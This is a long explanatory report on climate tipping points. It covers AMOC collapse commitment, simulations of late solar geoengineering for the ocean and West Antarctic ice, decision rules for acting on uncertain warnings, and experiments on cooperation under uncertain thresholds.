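Collapse came an average of 84 years after the world became committed to it, and no earlier than about 2060. If a signal appeared 25 years before the circulation stopped carrying heat north, it would come about 59 years too late for emissions cuts to prevent the collapse. The Gulf Stream's jump might give an earlier warning, because it came 25 years before the collapse began rather than before it ended. But the two results come from different models, so nobody can say whether the jump would come before the commitment in the real ocean.

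Holden told New Scientist that if the world is already committed, "we can't change that even now". The scenarios Simms describes support a narrower claim, that ending emissions would not prevent the collapse, because they do not include active cooling. The lack of cooling also helps explain why the result differs from that of the 2021 overshoot study, in which the AMOC could spend centuries above its threshold. In that study, warming fell back to 1.5°C, whereas Holden and colleagues stopped adding greenhouse gases but let the meltwater continue.

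Other scientists are cautious about the percentages. Till Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison finds the idea of committed collapse useful for managing risk, but thinks the real circulation's future behavior is still very uncertain. Jonathan Baker of the Met Office points out that the model has a coarse grid and is less sensitive than some others, which could affect its estimates. Each grid cell covers 5° of latitude and longitude, compared with about 1° in many leading models. Baker wants results from several models before anyone relies on the numbers. Lenton replies that nobody has had the computing power to repeat the exercise in finer detail, and that recent high-resolution work suggests the risk may be higher.

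The evidence on Greenland's meltwater is more mixed. The difference between 10% and 23% comes entirely from assumptions about melting. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater in a strongly eddying ocean* (2026) finds that the AMOC responds only weakly to meltwater in a model that represents eddies. If that is right, the 23% figure is less credible.

In *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm*, Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) used a method that concentrates computing time on the simulations most likely to produce a rare event. In their model, an AMOC transition under very high emissions was exceptionally unlikely this century, but its probability rose to 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200. The model left out Greenland's meltwater, so the true risk could be higher.

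These figures are consistent with those of Holden and colleagues. If the AMOC collapsed in 2150, 84 years after becoming committed to collapse, it would have become committed in about 2066. Because of this lag, the IPCC's medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100 does not rule out its becoming committed to collapse well before then.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, since they depend on one coarse model and uncertain melt rates. The long delay between commitment and collapse is more believable, because large parts of the ocean respond slowly in any model.

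### Warnings that are too late for prevention

Adaptation has a later deadline than prevention, because it only has to be ready before serious damage arrives. The condition becomes:

- confirmation + decision + preparation ≤ lead time + time from crossing to serious damage

In the earlier case, confirmation took 10 years and the decision took 5. If new energy systems, crops and coastal defences then took 30 years, they would be ready 45 years after the signal, or 20 years after the AMOC crossed its threshold. That would be too late to prevent the collapse, but if the collapse took a century, much of the damage might still lie ahead. A monsoon that failed within a few years would not leave that time, so people would need to prepare before any signal appeared.

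Cutting emissions can give people more time to adapt even when it can no longer prevent a collapse. In Holden and colleagues' simulations, continuing to emit for ten years after cuts could no longer prevent collapse shortened the average time to collapse from 84 years to 57.

Adaptation requires different information from prevention. A farmer deciding what to plant or an engineer designing a heating system needs to know how long the transition will last and what the new climate will be like. Du Plessis and colleagues note that a trend in stability shows neither. Both have to come from physical models, which may be least reliable after tipping, when the climate enters a state nobody has observed.

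Planners can work under this uncertainty by backcasting, which means starting from a possible future and working backwards to the decisions it would require. If northern Europe might need heating for much colder winters by 2100, and replacing the heating system would take 30 years, the work would have to start by 2070. Planners can then decide which cheaper steps would keep that option open until they know more. Du Plessis and colleagues cite Biesbroek and others, who recommend flexible combinations of measures because a decision today can rule out later options. Biesbroek and others also advise monitoring money, political will and institutions as well as the ocean, since the time available depends on them too.

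A false alarm also does less damage if it prompts adaptation than if it prompts SAI. Adapting to a collapse that never comes wastes money, but some measures, such as better insulation or stronger coastal defences, would be useful anyway. People can therefore begin some adaptation on weaker evidence, which shortens the confirmation delay.

Some people may act on a warning before scientists have finished checking it. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that expectations of tipping could affect financial systems long before tipping occurs. Thorsson says that Trex, a climate-risk firm that Holden also works with, briefed financial clients on the AMOC study while it was still under review. An investor can reasonably act on a 10% chance of collapse, but that chance would be far too low to justify deploying SAI.

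## Whether late solar geoengineering could stop a collapse

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) appeals to people who expect a late warning because it could work quickly. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, opposes treating SAI as an emergency measure but accepts that it seems to be the only climate policy tool that could act at short notice, possibly within months. That speed suggests a short action delay in the time budget, but the delay ends only when the cooling reaches whatever is tipping. For the Atlantic circulation and the West Antarctic ice, the part that must cool is largely the ocean below the surface, which responds much more slowly than the air.

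### Why the surface cools before the ocean

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would imitate a large volcanic eruption. Sulphur dioxide released into the stratosphere would form a thin haze of particles that reflects some sunlight back to space. The air, the land and the top layer of the ocean would cool soon afterwards. The planet cooled the year after Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted in 1815.

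The deep ocean is far larger than the surface layer and mostly cut off from it. The top 100 metres make up less than 3% of the ocean's average depth. Below that, heat moves through slow mixing and the sinking of cold water in a few polar regions, so heat that entered the deep ocean during decades of warming stays there long after the surface has cooled.

Cooling also does not replace the salt that the North Atlantic loses through extra fresh water and a weaker AMOC. It makes the water denser, but each further degree adds less. Cooling typical seawater from 10°C to 5°C raises its density by about 0.7 kilograms per cubic metre, while cooling it from 5°C to 0°C adds only about 0.4. Losing one gram of salt per kilogram of water lowers the density by about 0.8, twice what the second 5°C of cooling adds.

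### Gradual SAI from 2020 and abrupt SAI from 2080

Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024), in *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, tested how much these obstacles matter. They ran the climate model CESM2 three times with very high greenhouse gas emissions. The first run had no SAI. In the second, SAI began in 2020 and grew gradually to hold global warming at 1.5°C. In the third, the world warmed until 2080, when abrupt SAI brought warming back down to 1.5°C. In both SAI runs, an algorithm adjusted the amount of aerosol each simulated year based on the global temperature.

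| Result by 2100 | No SAI | SAI from 2020 | SAI from 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | Keeps rising | Stays at about 1.5°C | Returns to 1.5°C in about 10 years |
| Deep ocean heat | Rises | Rises less | As high as without SAI |
| AMOC strength | Roughly halves | Declines much less | Stops declining but does not recover |
| Heat the AMOC carries north | Roughly halves | Declines much less | No clear improvement |
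| Deep convection west of Greenland's southern tip | Stops around 2050 | Stops about a decade later, with isolated returns | Does not restart |
| Deep convection east of it | Stops around 2060 | Continues | Returns for a single year |

Deep convection is the winter sinking of surface water that ARIA's programme watches in the subpolar gyre, and it helps to drive the AMOC.

Even early SAI did not stop the ocean from warming. In 2020 the deep water had not yet caught up with surface warming, so it kept absorbing heat from above. The algorithm held the surface at 1.5°C, which left the planet taking in slightly more energy than it gave off.

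Late SAI failed to restart convection mainly because the water had become too fresh. Early SAI roughly halved the loss of salinity, while late SAI hardly changed it. Pflüger and colleagues suggest that extra fresh water weakened convection and then the AMOC, which set off the salt feedback. By 2080 this feedback had been running for decades, and the cooling could not make the water dense enough to overcome it.

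The subpolar North Atlantic became colder than in the 2020s in both SAI runs, but the cold area was larger and colder in the late run. SAI had removed the greenhouse warming that would otherwise have offset the heat lost because the AMOC was weak. A government that used SAI to protect Europe from an AMOC collapse might therefore first make Europe colder for some time.

### How much the 2080 experiment can prove

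Pflüger and colleagues describe their scenarios as extreme cases, not plausible or desirable futures. With lower emissions, less heat and fresh water would have built up by 2080, so late SAI might work better. They argue that the extreme case is still informative, because if a change is hard to reverse with abrupt cooling, it would probably also be hard to reverse with a slower programme starting at the same time.

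The third run also ended only 20 years after SAI began. A few winters of convection could occur by chance, which would bring more salt north and make a revival more likely. Other models may behave differently, since many do not show convection shutting down at all. However, the model may have understated the freshening because its ice sheets could not shrink, and meltwater from Greenland would probably have made the water even fresher.

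The largest gap for an emergency plan is that the AMOC weakened in these runs but did not tip. In their review *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) found no simulations of SAI restoring an AMOC that had begun to tip. They warn that once the AMOC weakened or tipped, sea ice could spread over the North Atlantic and shield the water from the cold air, so further cooling might not help and could do harm. If the AMOC shows hysteresis, restoring it could also require very strong cooling for many decades.

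The AMOC result is still the most encouraging for late SAI. If the AMOC had not yet crossed the threshold, stopping its decline might be enough to prevent a collapse. A warning after the crossing would be much less useful, because the AMOC would have to recover, which it did not do in this experiment.

Timing also matters for a very different intervention, a dam across the Bering Strait between Alaska and Russia. Soons and Dijkstra (2025) simulated one in *A Constructed Closure of the Bering Strait can Prevent an AMOC Tipping*. If the AMOC had weakened by less than about 6% since pre-industrial times, an early closure allowed up to 500 billion more tonnes of carbon emissions before the AMOC tipped. If it had weakened further, the dam made it tip at lower emissions. Rahmstorf and Caesar estimate that the AMOC, which now runs at about 17 sverdrups, has weakened by two sverdrups, or roughly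 10%. If that disputed estimate and this simplified model are both right, it may already be too late for the dam to help.

### Start dates and the West Antarctic ice

West Antarctica is a harder case because warm water melts the ice shelves from below and can set off marine ice sheet instability. In *Climate intervention on a high-emissions pathway*, Sutter, Jones and colleagues (2023) simulated the ice until the year 3000 with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) starting in 2020, 2040, 2060 or 2080. They ran each scenario with 17 versions of an ice sheet model that matched recent observations reasonably well.

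| Emissions | SAI starts | Share of simulations in which West Antarctica collapses | Median Antarctic contribution to sea level by 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2020 | About a quarter | 0.5 m |
| Very high | 2040 | 70% | 0.9 m |
| Very high | 2060 | 76% | 1.2 m |
| Very high | 2080 | 82% | 1.4 m |
| Medium | 2040 | 35% | – |
| Medium | Never | About two-thirds | – |
| Low | Never | 24% | 0.75 m |

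Each scenario has only 17 simulations, so the increases from 70% to 76% and from 76% to 82% each reflect one simulation. They are weak evidence that waiting from 2040 to 2080 matters much. The increase between 2020 and 2040 is far larger, so under very high emissions the useful starting date in this model has passed or nearly passed. Under medium emissions, which Sutter and colleagues consider closer to current policies, SAI could still prevent collapse in most simulations if it began by 2040.

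Much of this is because the ocean responds slowly. Even when SAI began in 2020, the water below the surface around Antarctica warmed by another 0.5 to 0.7°C by 2300. In the few simulations where Thwaites Glacier was already close to its tipping point, this warming was sometimes enough to cause a collapse. When SAI began in 2060 or later under very high emissions, the surface of the Ross Ice Shelf was already melting widely. The shelf then broke up and no longer held back the glaciers behind it.

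These late interventions were not designed to bring temperatures back down, unlike the 2080 run of Pflüger and colleagues. Sutter and colleagues think stronger cooling could delay the collapse further. In their results, SAI reduced sea level rise even where it failed to prevent a collapse. Without SAI, very high emissions caused Antarctica to add about three to four metres to sea level by 3000, more than twice the median with SAI from 2080. The slower rise would give coastal cities much more time to adapt, but SAI would probably have to continue for centuries or even millennia while greenhouse gas concentrations remained high.

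### Where to inject the particles

SAI could also harm the ice if governments injected the aerosols in the wrong place. The University of Washington's *Injecting sulfate particles into stratosphere won't fully offset climate change* (2012) describes an early study, led by Kelly McCusker, which found that adding sulfate later this century could not recreate today's climate because it would not offset the changes in winds and currents that carbon dioxide causes.

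Injecting sulfate into the stratosphere could endanger Antarctic ice shelves, because the particles absorb some heat and warm the stratosphere. In the simulations McCusker, Battisti and Bitz (2015) describe in *Inability of stratospheric sulfate aerosol injections to preserve the West Antarctic Ice Sheet*, this warming strengthened the winds around Antarctica and shifted them towards the pole, which drew up more warm deep water beneath the ice shelves.

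Later work suggests that the problem depends on the injection site. According to Futerman and colleagues, injection in the Southern Hemisphere shifts the winds towards the equator instead. They also cite simulations in which injection at several latitudes could prevent much of the Antarctic ice sheet from collapsing, but only by limiting global warming to 0.5°C, about 0.9°C cooler than today. Sutter and colleagues did not find the extra upwelling in their climate simulations.

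Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) modelled stratospheric aerosol injection in *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* and found that it could either raise or lower the risk to the Antarctic ice sheet, depending on the injection strategy. For the same global temperature target, injection at high latitudes better protected the Greenland ice sheet, while injection at low latitudes better protected the Amazon and coral reefs.

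A gradual programme would let engineers adjust the aerosol injections as they observed the effects. In an emergency, they would have to quickly choose a strategy to protect one threatened part of the climate system, and that strategy might harm another.

### The evidence on 15 tipping elements

Futerman and colleagues reviewed 15 tipping elements and related feedbacks. They mostly assumed peak shaving, in which stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) limits the worst of the warming while governments cut emissions and later remove greenhouse gases from the air. For nine of the 15, they judged that SAI would probably reduce the pressures that cause tipping, at least in part. For four, they could not tell whether it would help or harm. They rated the evidence as weak or very weak for eight of the 15 and as strong for none.

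These judgements mostly concern SAI that begins before a threshold. Futerman and colleagues consider reversing a collapse that has started much harder and more uncertain, although the prospects vary:

- **Arctic summer sea ice** should return if the air cools enough, because its loss does not sustain itself.
- **Permafrost** would stop thawing in many places, but cooling could not retrieve the carbon dioxide and methane it had already released.
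- **The Greenland ice sheet** melts mainly from above, so cooler air would help it quickly. One study estimated that a moderate SAI programme from 2020 to 2070 would reduce its ice loss by 15% to 20%, and a later one put the average reduction at 35%.
- **The Amazon** depends heavily on dry-season rainfall, which SAI might not restore even if it restored the global temperature.

The studies disagree about whether stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) could save the Greenland ice sheet after it had tipped. Two found that sufficiently fast cooling could reverse a collapse, while another found that hysteresis prevented rapid regrowth. Greenland is still a better candidate for late SAI than West Antarctica, because SAI directly cools the air that melts Greenland's ice, and the ice sheet responds so slowly that it may still be able to recover long after tipping.

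### The argument against an emergency plan

*Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015) bases its objection to emergency use on three properties of a tipping element: how predictable its tipping is, how fast it tips and whether the change is reversible. Slow elements such as ice sheets may give no reliable warning and may lose their stability long before anyone notices a change. Restoring the original state would probably require cooling the planet below its earlier temperature, and even that might fail.

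Fast tipping elements, such as monsoons, respond to regional changes, whereas stratospheric aerosol injection alters the climate of the whole planet and affects rainfall unevenly. Using it to keep one monsoon from collapsing could therefore endanger other regions.

Sillmann and colleagues add that scientists would have to use climate models to decide how much SAI to deploy. If the same models had failed to predict the tipping, they would probably be too insensitive to changes in forcing, and scientists relying on them might choose too much cooling. This is a good objection when the emergency comes as a surprise, but it is weaker when a model has predicted the tipping correctly, since that model would then be a reasonable guide to the response.

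Lenton, one of the co-authors, argued against emergency use again in 2018. According to Global Tipping Points' *Solar geoengineering* (2023), he ruled out using SAI to reverse tipping already under way. He saw some hope of preventing tipping in fast-responding systems such as monsoons and Arctic sea ice, because they should give the best early warnings. But SAI is poorly suited to a regional monsoon failure, and Arctic summer sea ice probably has no tipping point. A global emergency intervention would therefore be most useful for other systems, whose warnings are less clear.

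Another objection is political. Sillmann and colleagues point out that people declare emergencies rather than discover them, and that a declaration can suspend normal politics. Horton warns that such a declaration concentrates power in a few hands, but thinks institutions could limit abuse of that power.

*Global Tipping Points* describes an early consensus that geoengineering would not provide an emergency response to tipping, citing Horton and Lenton. Both co-wrote the 2015 paper with Sillmann, so the agreement is narrower than it sounds. The later simulations by Pflüger and Sutter are better evidence because they tested late stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) directly.

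### The case for keeping SAI in reserve

Horton concedes that scientists cannot rule out a dangerous tipping point that nobody has identified, and that no other tool could cool the planet at short notice. This is a reason to keep SAI available. Before anyone used it, Horton would still want convincing answers about whether SAI works and at what risk, whether adaptation could be enough, and whether the system has already crossed its threshold. If it has, Horton would ask whether it can return, and if it hasn't, whether anyone can detect a warning.

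Keeping SAI in reserve also avoids imposing its risks unless the need arises. Those risks include international conflict, weaker efforts to cut emissions and rapid warming if the injections suddenly stop. Late SAI can also help without stopping a collapse. In the simulations it cooled the surface within about a decade, halted the decline of the AMOC and slowed the loss of Antarctic ice. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, says in AGU's *Emergency atmospheric geoengineering wouldn't save the oceans* (2024) that SAI might slow or prevent tipping but "cannot magically restore things".

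The usual reply is that stratospheric aerosol injection works better if it begins earlier. *Climate engineering reconsidered* notes that warnings could be unreliable or come too late, and that there could be a case for starting before any appeared. It adds that starting that early would create new dangers, which the benefits might not justify, and that countries might not agree to it. Horton prefers peak shaving, in which injections rise gradually to a modest level and fall as emissions decline.

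Governments that wait for a clear warning may lose the chance to prevent some ocean changes with SAI, while those that act early must accept its risks on the basis of a general estimate of danger, without knowing whether a collapse was coming. The simulations show that early SAI protects the ocean much better than late SAI, but not that its benefits exceed its risks. They also show that keeping SAI in reserve is a poor reason to postpone emissions cuts, because the heat and fresh water that accumulate during the delay make late SAI less effective.

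### How SAI could confuse later warnings

Once SAI began, people would still need to know whether the danger was growing, but several of the measurements they use today would become harder to interpret.

When greenhouse gases alone warm the world, the AMOC tends to weaken as the temperature rises, so global temperature is a rough guide to its condition. Under SAI, temperature is no longer a reliable guide. Both SAI runs by Pflüger and colleagues reached about 1.5°C, but the AMOC was much weaker in the run that started SAI late. A government could therefore meet its temperature target while the AMOC remained in danger. Futerman and colleagues make a similar point about rainfall and other pressures on tipping elements, which may no longer change in step with global temperature. Thresholds given as levels of global warming would then be less useful.

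The temperature fingerprint of the AMOC, which compares the subpolar gyre's temperature with the global average, could also be misleading. In the late SAI run, the North Atlantic became unusually cold although the AMOC had stopped weakening. An analyst relying on the earlier relationship between temperature and AMOC strength might conclude that the weakening was continuing.

Statistical indicators would also react late. The system in the earlier example would reach its threshold after 200 years. If SAI stopped its approach in year 150, with a quarter of the distance left, the true autocorrelation would stay at 0.61 from then on. But the estimate from a 50-year window would be only about 0.55 in year 150, and it would keep rising until year 200 as the earlier, more stable years dropped out of the window. During those 50 years, the system would appear to be still losing stability, even though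 SAI had halted the loss.

Variance could also rise or fall without any change in stability if SAI altered the size of the random disturbances to the AMOC. Futerman and colleagues consider it unclear whether SAI would have this effect. SAI would add a second forcing that opposes the first, one of the conditions in which Du Plessis and colleagues expect the standard indicators to fail. Once SAI began, it would make no sense to predict a tipping date by extending the earlier trend.

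It might take generations to see whether stratospheric aerosol injection was working in Antarctica. Sutter and colleagues found that the emissions pathway would not discernibly affect how much ice the ice sheet loses this century.

A steady indicator could also hide how much the system depended on continued SAI. Suppose that in the same example greenhouse gases kept rising while SAI held the system in place until year 210. The autocorrelation would have been level for ten years, even though the system would have crossed its threshold in year 200 without SAI. If the injections stopped suddenly, the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years and the system would cross the threshold almost at once, long before a 50-year window could show the change.

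## How governments and groups respond to warnings

The time budget counts a government's decision as a delay of some years, but a government may also decide not to act. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely the warning is to be right, how much acting would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

### When an uncertain warning justifies action

The cost-loss rule gives the simplest answer. It is worth acting when:

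- p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harmful event if nobody acts, L is the loss that action would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. *Early warning systems and end-user decision-making* (de Elía, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related rule to show how the way a warning system is set up affects the losses its users avoid.

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a warning raised the probability of tipping from 10% to 31%. Action is then worthwhile if it costs less than 31% of the loss it would avoid. If no warning comes, action is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 3% of that loss. The warning system therefore affects the decision only for actions that cost between 3% and 31% of the avoidable loss, because cheaper actions are worth taking even without a warning and more expensive ones are not worth taking even after one.

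The case for acting weakens if the warning comes late. Suppose that a warning has a 31% chance of being right, tipping causes a loss of 100, and action costs 20. Action that prevents the whole loss saves 31 on average, so it is worth the cost. If the warning comes so late that action prevents only half the loss, the average saving falls to 15.5, and the same action is no longer justified.

The table adds up the costs and losses across all 1,000 systems:

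| Policy | Total if action costs 20 | Total if action costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act early on every system, without waiting for warnings | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Act on each warning, preventing the whole loss | 7,200 | 3,300 |
| Act on each warning, preventing half the loss | 11,200 | 7,300 |

When action is expensive, following timely warnings is the best policy, but following late ones is worse than ignoring them. When action is cheap and warnings come late, the best policy is to act everywhere at the start.

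Decision-makers rarely have such clear numbers. According to Du Plessis and colleagues, they would need to know, at least roughly, the possible futures, the available actions, and the costs and benefits of each action. People are more likely to know these for the near future, so longer-range warnings call for more caution. Costs and benefits also differ between populations. For stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), many of the risks that C would have to include are very hard to price.

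Under the rule, a 10% chance of losing 100 is also no worse than a certain loss of 10. But a government could reasonably pay more than 10 to avoid that risk if it could not recover from the loss.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm wastes the cost of acting and may also make people less willing to act on the next warning. Du Plessis and colleagues count this loss of credibility among the costs of false positives, but do not estimate its size. If K is the future harm from lost trust, the rule becomes:

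- p × L > C + (1 − p) × K

In the example where action costs 20 and prevents the whole loss, acting on a 31% warning saves 11 more than it costs. That advantage disappears if K is more than about 16, so a modest loss of trust could make a marginal warning not worth acting on.

A false alarm is also likely to come before a correct warning. If each warning has a 31% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that the first two are both wrong. People might then abandon the warning system even though it was performing as its designers expected.

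A correct warning can look like a false alarm. If governments respond with stratospheric aerosol injection and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation does not collapse, nobody will know for certain whether the cooling prevented a collapse or none was coming. People could dispute the need for the injections for as long as they continued.

Du Plessis and colleagues recommend stating probabilities and time limits openly, which can protect forecasters' credibility. They also cite an argument that the precautionary principle, often invoked in public discussion of tipping points, can undermine scientific credibility. A forecast that gives an event a 31% chance is not wrong just because the event does not happen. With many weather forecasts, people can check whether about 31% of such events occurred, but there is only one AMOC, so its forecasts cannot build such a record.

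### When a warning system stays silent

A warning system can influence people even when it gives no warning. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a decision-maker who benefits from putting more pressure on a system but does not know where its tipping point is. The University of Augsburg's summary of the study, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, uses the example of a fishery.

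In the model, a tipping indicator rises as the system approaches its tipping point. *Balancing the Risk of Tipping* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses autocorrelation as its example. The designers choose a trigger value, and the decision-maker receives a warning if the indicator exceeds it. The warning is binary, so the decision-maker doesn't learn how far the indicator has passed the trigger.

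Without an early warning indicator, a decision-maker can find a threshold only by crossing it. Having an indicator makes the decision-maker more cautious at first, because a small increase in fishing may reveal a nearby threshold before a larger increase crosses it.

If no warning comes, a decision-maker infers that the tipping point is probably still some way off and takes more risk. The total risk of tipping can then be higher than without a warning system.

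Suppose a fishery safely lands 50,000 tonnes a year and would collapse at some annual catch between 50,000 and 100,000 tonnes, with every level equally likely. The managers consider increases of 10,000 tonnes and accept up to a 10% risk of collapse for each increase. Without an indicator, the first increase has a 20% chance of causing a collapse, so they stay at 50,000 tonnes.

Suppose the managers now have an indicator that gives no false alarms and detects 80% of thresholds that lie within the next 10,000 tonnes. If it gives no warning, the risk of the first increase falls to about 5%, and they go ahead. If there is still no warning, they also accept the next two increases, which carry risks of about 6% and 9%. They stop at 80,000 tonnes because the risk of a fourth increase would be 17%. At the outset, this plan has a 12% chance of causing a collapse, whereas staying at 50,000 tonnes carried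 no risk.

The managers may still be better off on average, because they usually catch more fish. Diekert and colleagues identify this trade-off, which affects where to set the trigger for a warning. A lower trigger causes more false alarms but makes the absence of a warning more reassuring. According to the University of Augsburg, the trigger should always lie between the value that gives the largest economic gain and the value that reduces risk the most.

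*Early warning systems* (Heyen, Diekert and colleagues, 2025) finds that the best design depends on the size of the possible damage and on attitudes to risk. For a collapse as serious as that of the AMOC, most governments would presumably want a trigger near the safer end of that range.

In the model, people's actions directly control how close the system comes to tipping. A fishing fleet can stay in port, but governments cannot quickly reverse warming, so the absence of a warning is less reassuring for the climate than for a fishery.

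Governments already plan around monitored signals. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and water supply, tracks several indicators of rising seas. According to *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, these include projected sea-level rise, how often storm surge barriers close, how much sand the coast needs and how land use is changing. The signals can prompt new research or a change of policy while long-term options stay open. This approach suits adaptation, which can proceed in steps.

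### Why uncertain thresholds weaken cooperation

Preventing a tipping point by cutting emissions requires many governments to act, and each can gain by leaving the cost to others. Researchers study this problem with threshold games, in which players pay into a common fund and all lose money if the total falls short of a threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, and a group could buy only 100 at the lower price, so groups also needed to buy some at €1.

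Near the threshold, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips, the chip is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, so a selfish player would not buy it, even though it is worth €7.50 to the group of ten. A selfish player would stop buying once the range exceeded 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

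The students behaved much as this calculation predicts:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups facing wider ranges were almost certain to fail. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, found that uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not have this effect. Cooperation seems to depend more on knowing where the threshold is than on knowing exactly how bad the loss would be.

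### Warnings that arrive halfway through the game

Those players knew the range from the start, whereas a real warning would come after years of greater uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore introduced a surprise warning midway through a game. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each player $40. Players could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

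Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, a 70% cut in uncertainty, and others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, a 90% cut.

The 70% cut had no significant effect. After the 90% cut, groups contributed significantly more than groups that received no warning, and about as much as groups that had known the threshold all along. With the precise warning, 70% of groups reached $120, compared with 30% with no warning. But there were only ten groups of each kind, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

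Most groups took a surprising risk even when warned precisely. Only two of the ten reached $132, which would have made them completely safe and required only $2 more per player than $120.

In that experiment, the warning narrowed the range but left its middle at $120. A real warning might also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested this kind of warning in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four per round. A nearer threshold meant that the group had to contribute more. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

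| What the group knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | – |
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | – |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |
| 100–200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |

Both warnings made groups contribute much more in the second half. But warned groups were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around that level from the start. With 25 groups of each kind, the gap between 28% and 36% is two groups, so the experiment cannot rule out a small benefit from the more precise warning.

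Timing probably explains part of the failure. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by halfway, roughly what cooperation under the original range required, needed 90 more in the last five rounds, when its five players could contribute at most 100. Almost everyone had to give the maximum in almost every round. But 36% of the groups that knew the exact threshold from the start also failed to reach 150, so lateness does not explain all of the failure.

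The players' second pledges, made after the warning, predicted their contributions much better than their first pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that countries should have to submit new climate pledges after a sufficiently precise warning.

### How far token games represent states

The games isolate one real difficulty, that each player can let others pay, but they omit much of what makes international action hard. The players were equal and anonymous and risked only small sums. Governments differ in wealth and in responsibility for emissions, and they answer to voters and industries, while many of the people who would suffer from a collapse have not yet been born.

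Inequality does not rule out cooperation, at least when people can communicate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and others in which the rules made poor players contribute the maximum in the first three rounds and rich players contribute nothing. The rich players then continued to give much less. Letting everyone announce pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich could promise to make up the difference.

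The warnings in both of Hurlstone's experiments were also always true, so players didn't have to consider whether the new range was a false alarm. Nor had any group experienced a false alarm before. These games may therefore overstate how strongly governments would respond to a statistical signal.

The experiments may understate how uncertain real climate thresholds are. Hurlstone and colleagues think their original range of $0 to $240 was wider than the real uncertainty, which they take to be the gap between 1.5°C and 2°C. However, those figures are policy targets, not measured thresholds. Abrams and colleagues place Greenland's threshold anywhere from 0.8°C to 3.4°C, or about 60% either side of the middle. The warning that raised contributions in the 2025 experiment left a range of only 10% either side.

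The exact percentages from these games should not be applied to climate negotiations. The general finding that vague thresholds weaken cooperation is better supported, because it appears in several experiments and follows from the players' incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need to create their own penalties instead of relying on fear of a tipping point. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that do not join.

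The threshold games are less informative about SAI than about emissions cuts. Emissions cuts need contributions from many countries, but a few countries could carry out SAI without the rest. The main difficulty would then be agreeing on whether to use SAI and who controls it, which none of the games described here tests.

### Decades of warnings about coral reefs

Warm-water coral reefs are the best real example of an early warning, because scientists warned about them long before the reefs reached their threshold. Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the water is too hot for too long, they expel the algae and turn white, or bleach. They can recover if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise many die.

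The first global mass coral bleaching occurred in 1998. A year later, the marine biologist Ove Hoegh-Guldberg warned that equally severe events were likely to become common within 20 years. Global bleaching events followed in 2010 and from 2014 to 2017, and a fourth began in 2023. In 2018, the IPCC projected that reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C.

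These warnings came from observed bleaching and knowledge of how much heat corals can stand, not from critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the classic statistical signals for coral reefs as weak and inconsistent, and flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states, as more informative.

Global Tipping Points reported in 2025 that reefs were crossing their threshold and described their dieback as unprecedented. The University of Leeds' *'New reality' as world reaches first climate tipping point* says that nearly a billion people and a quarter of all marine life depend on these reefs. Unless warming reverses, only small refuges may remain.

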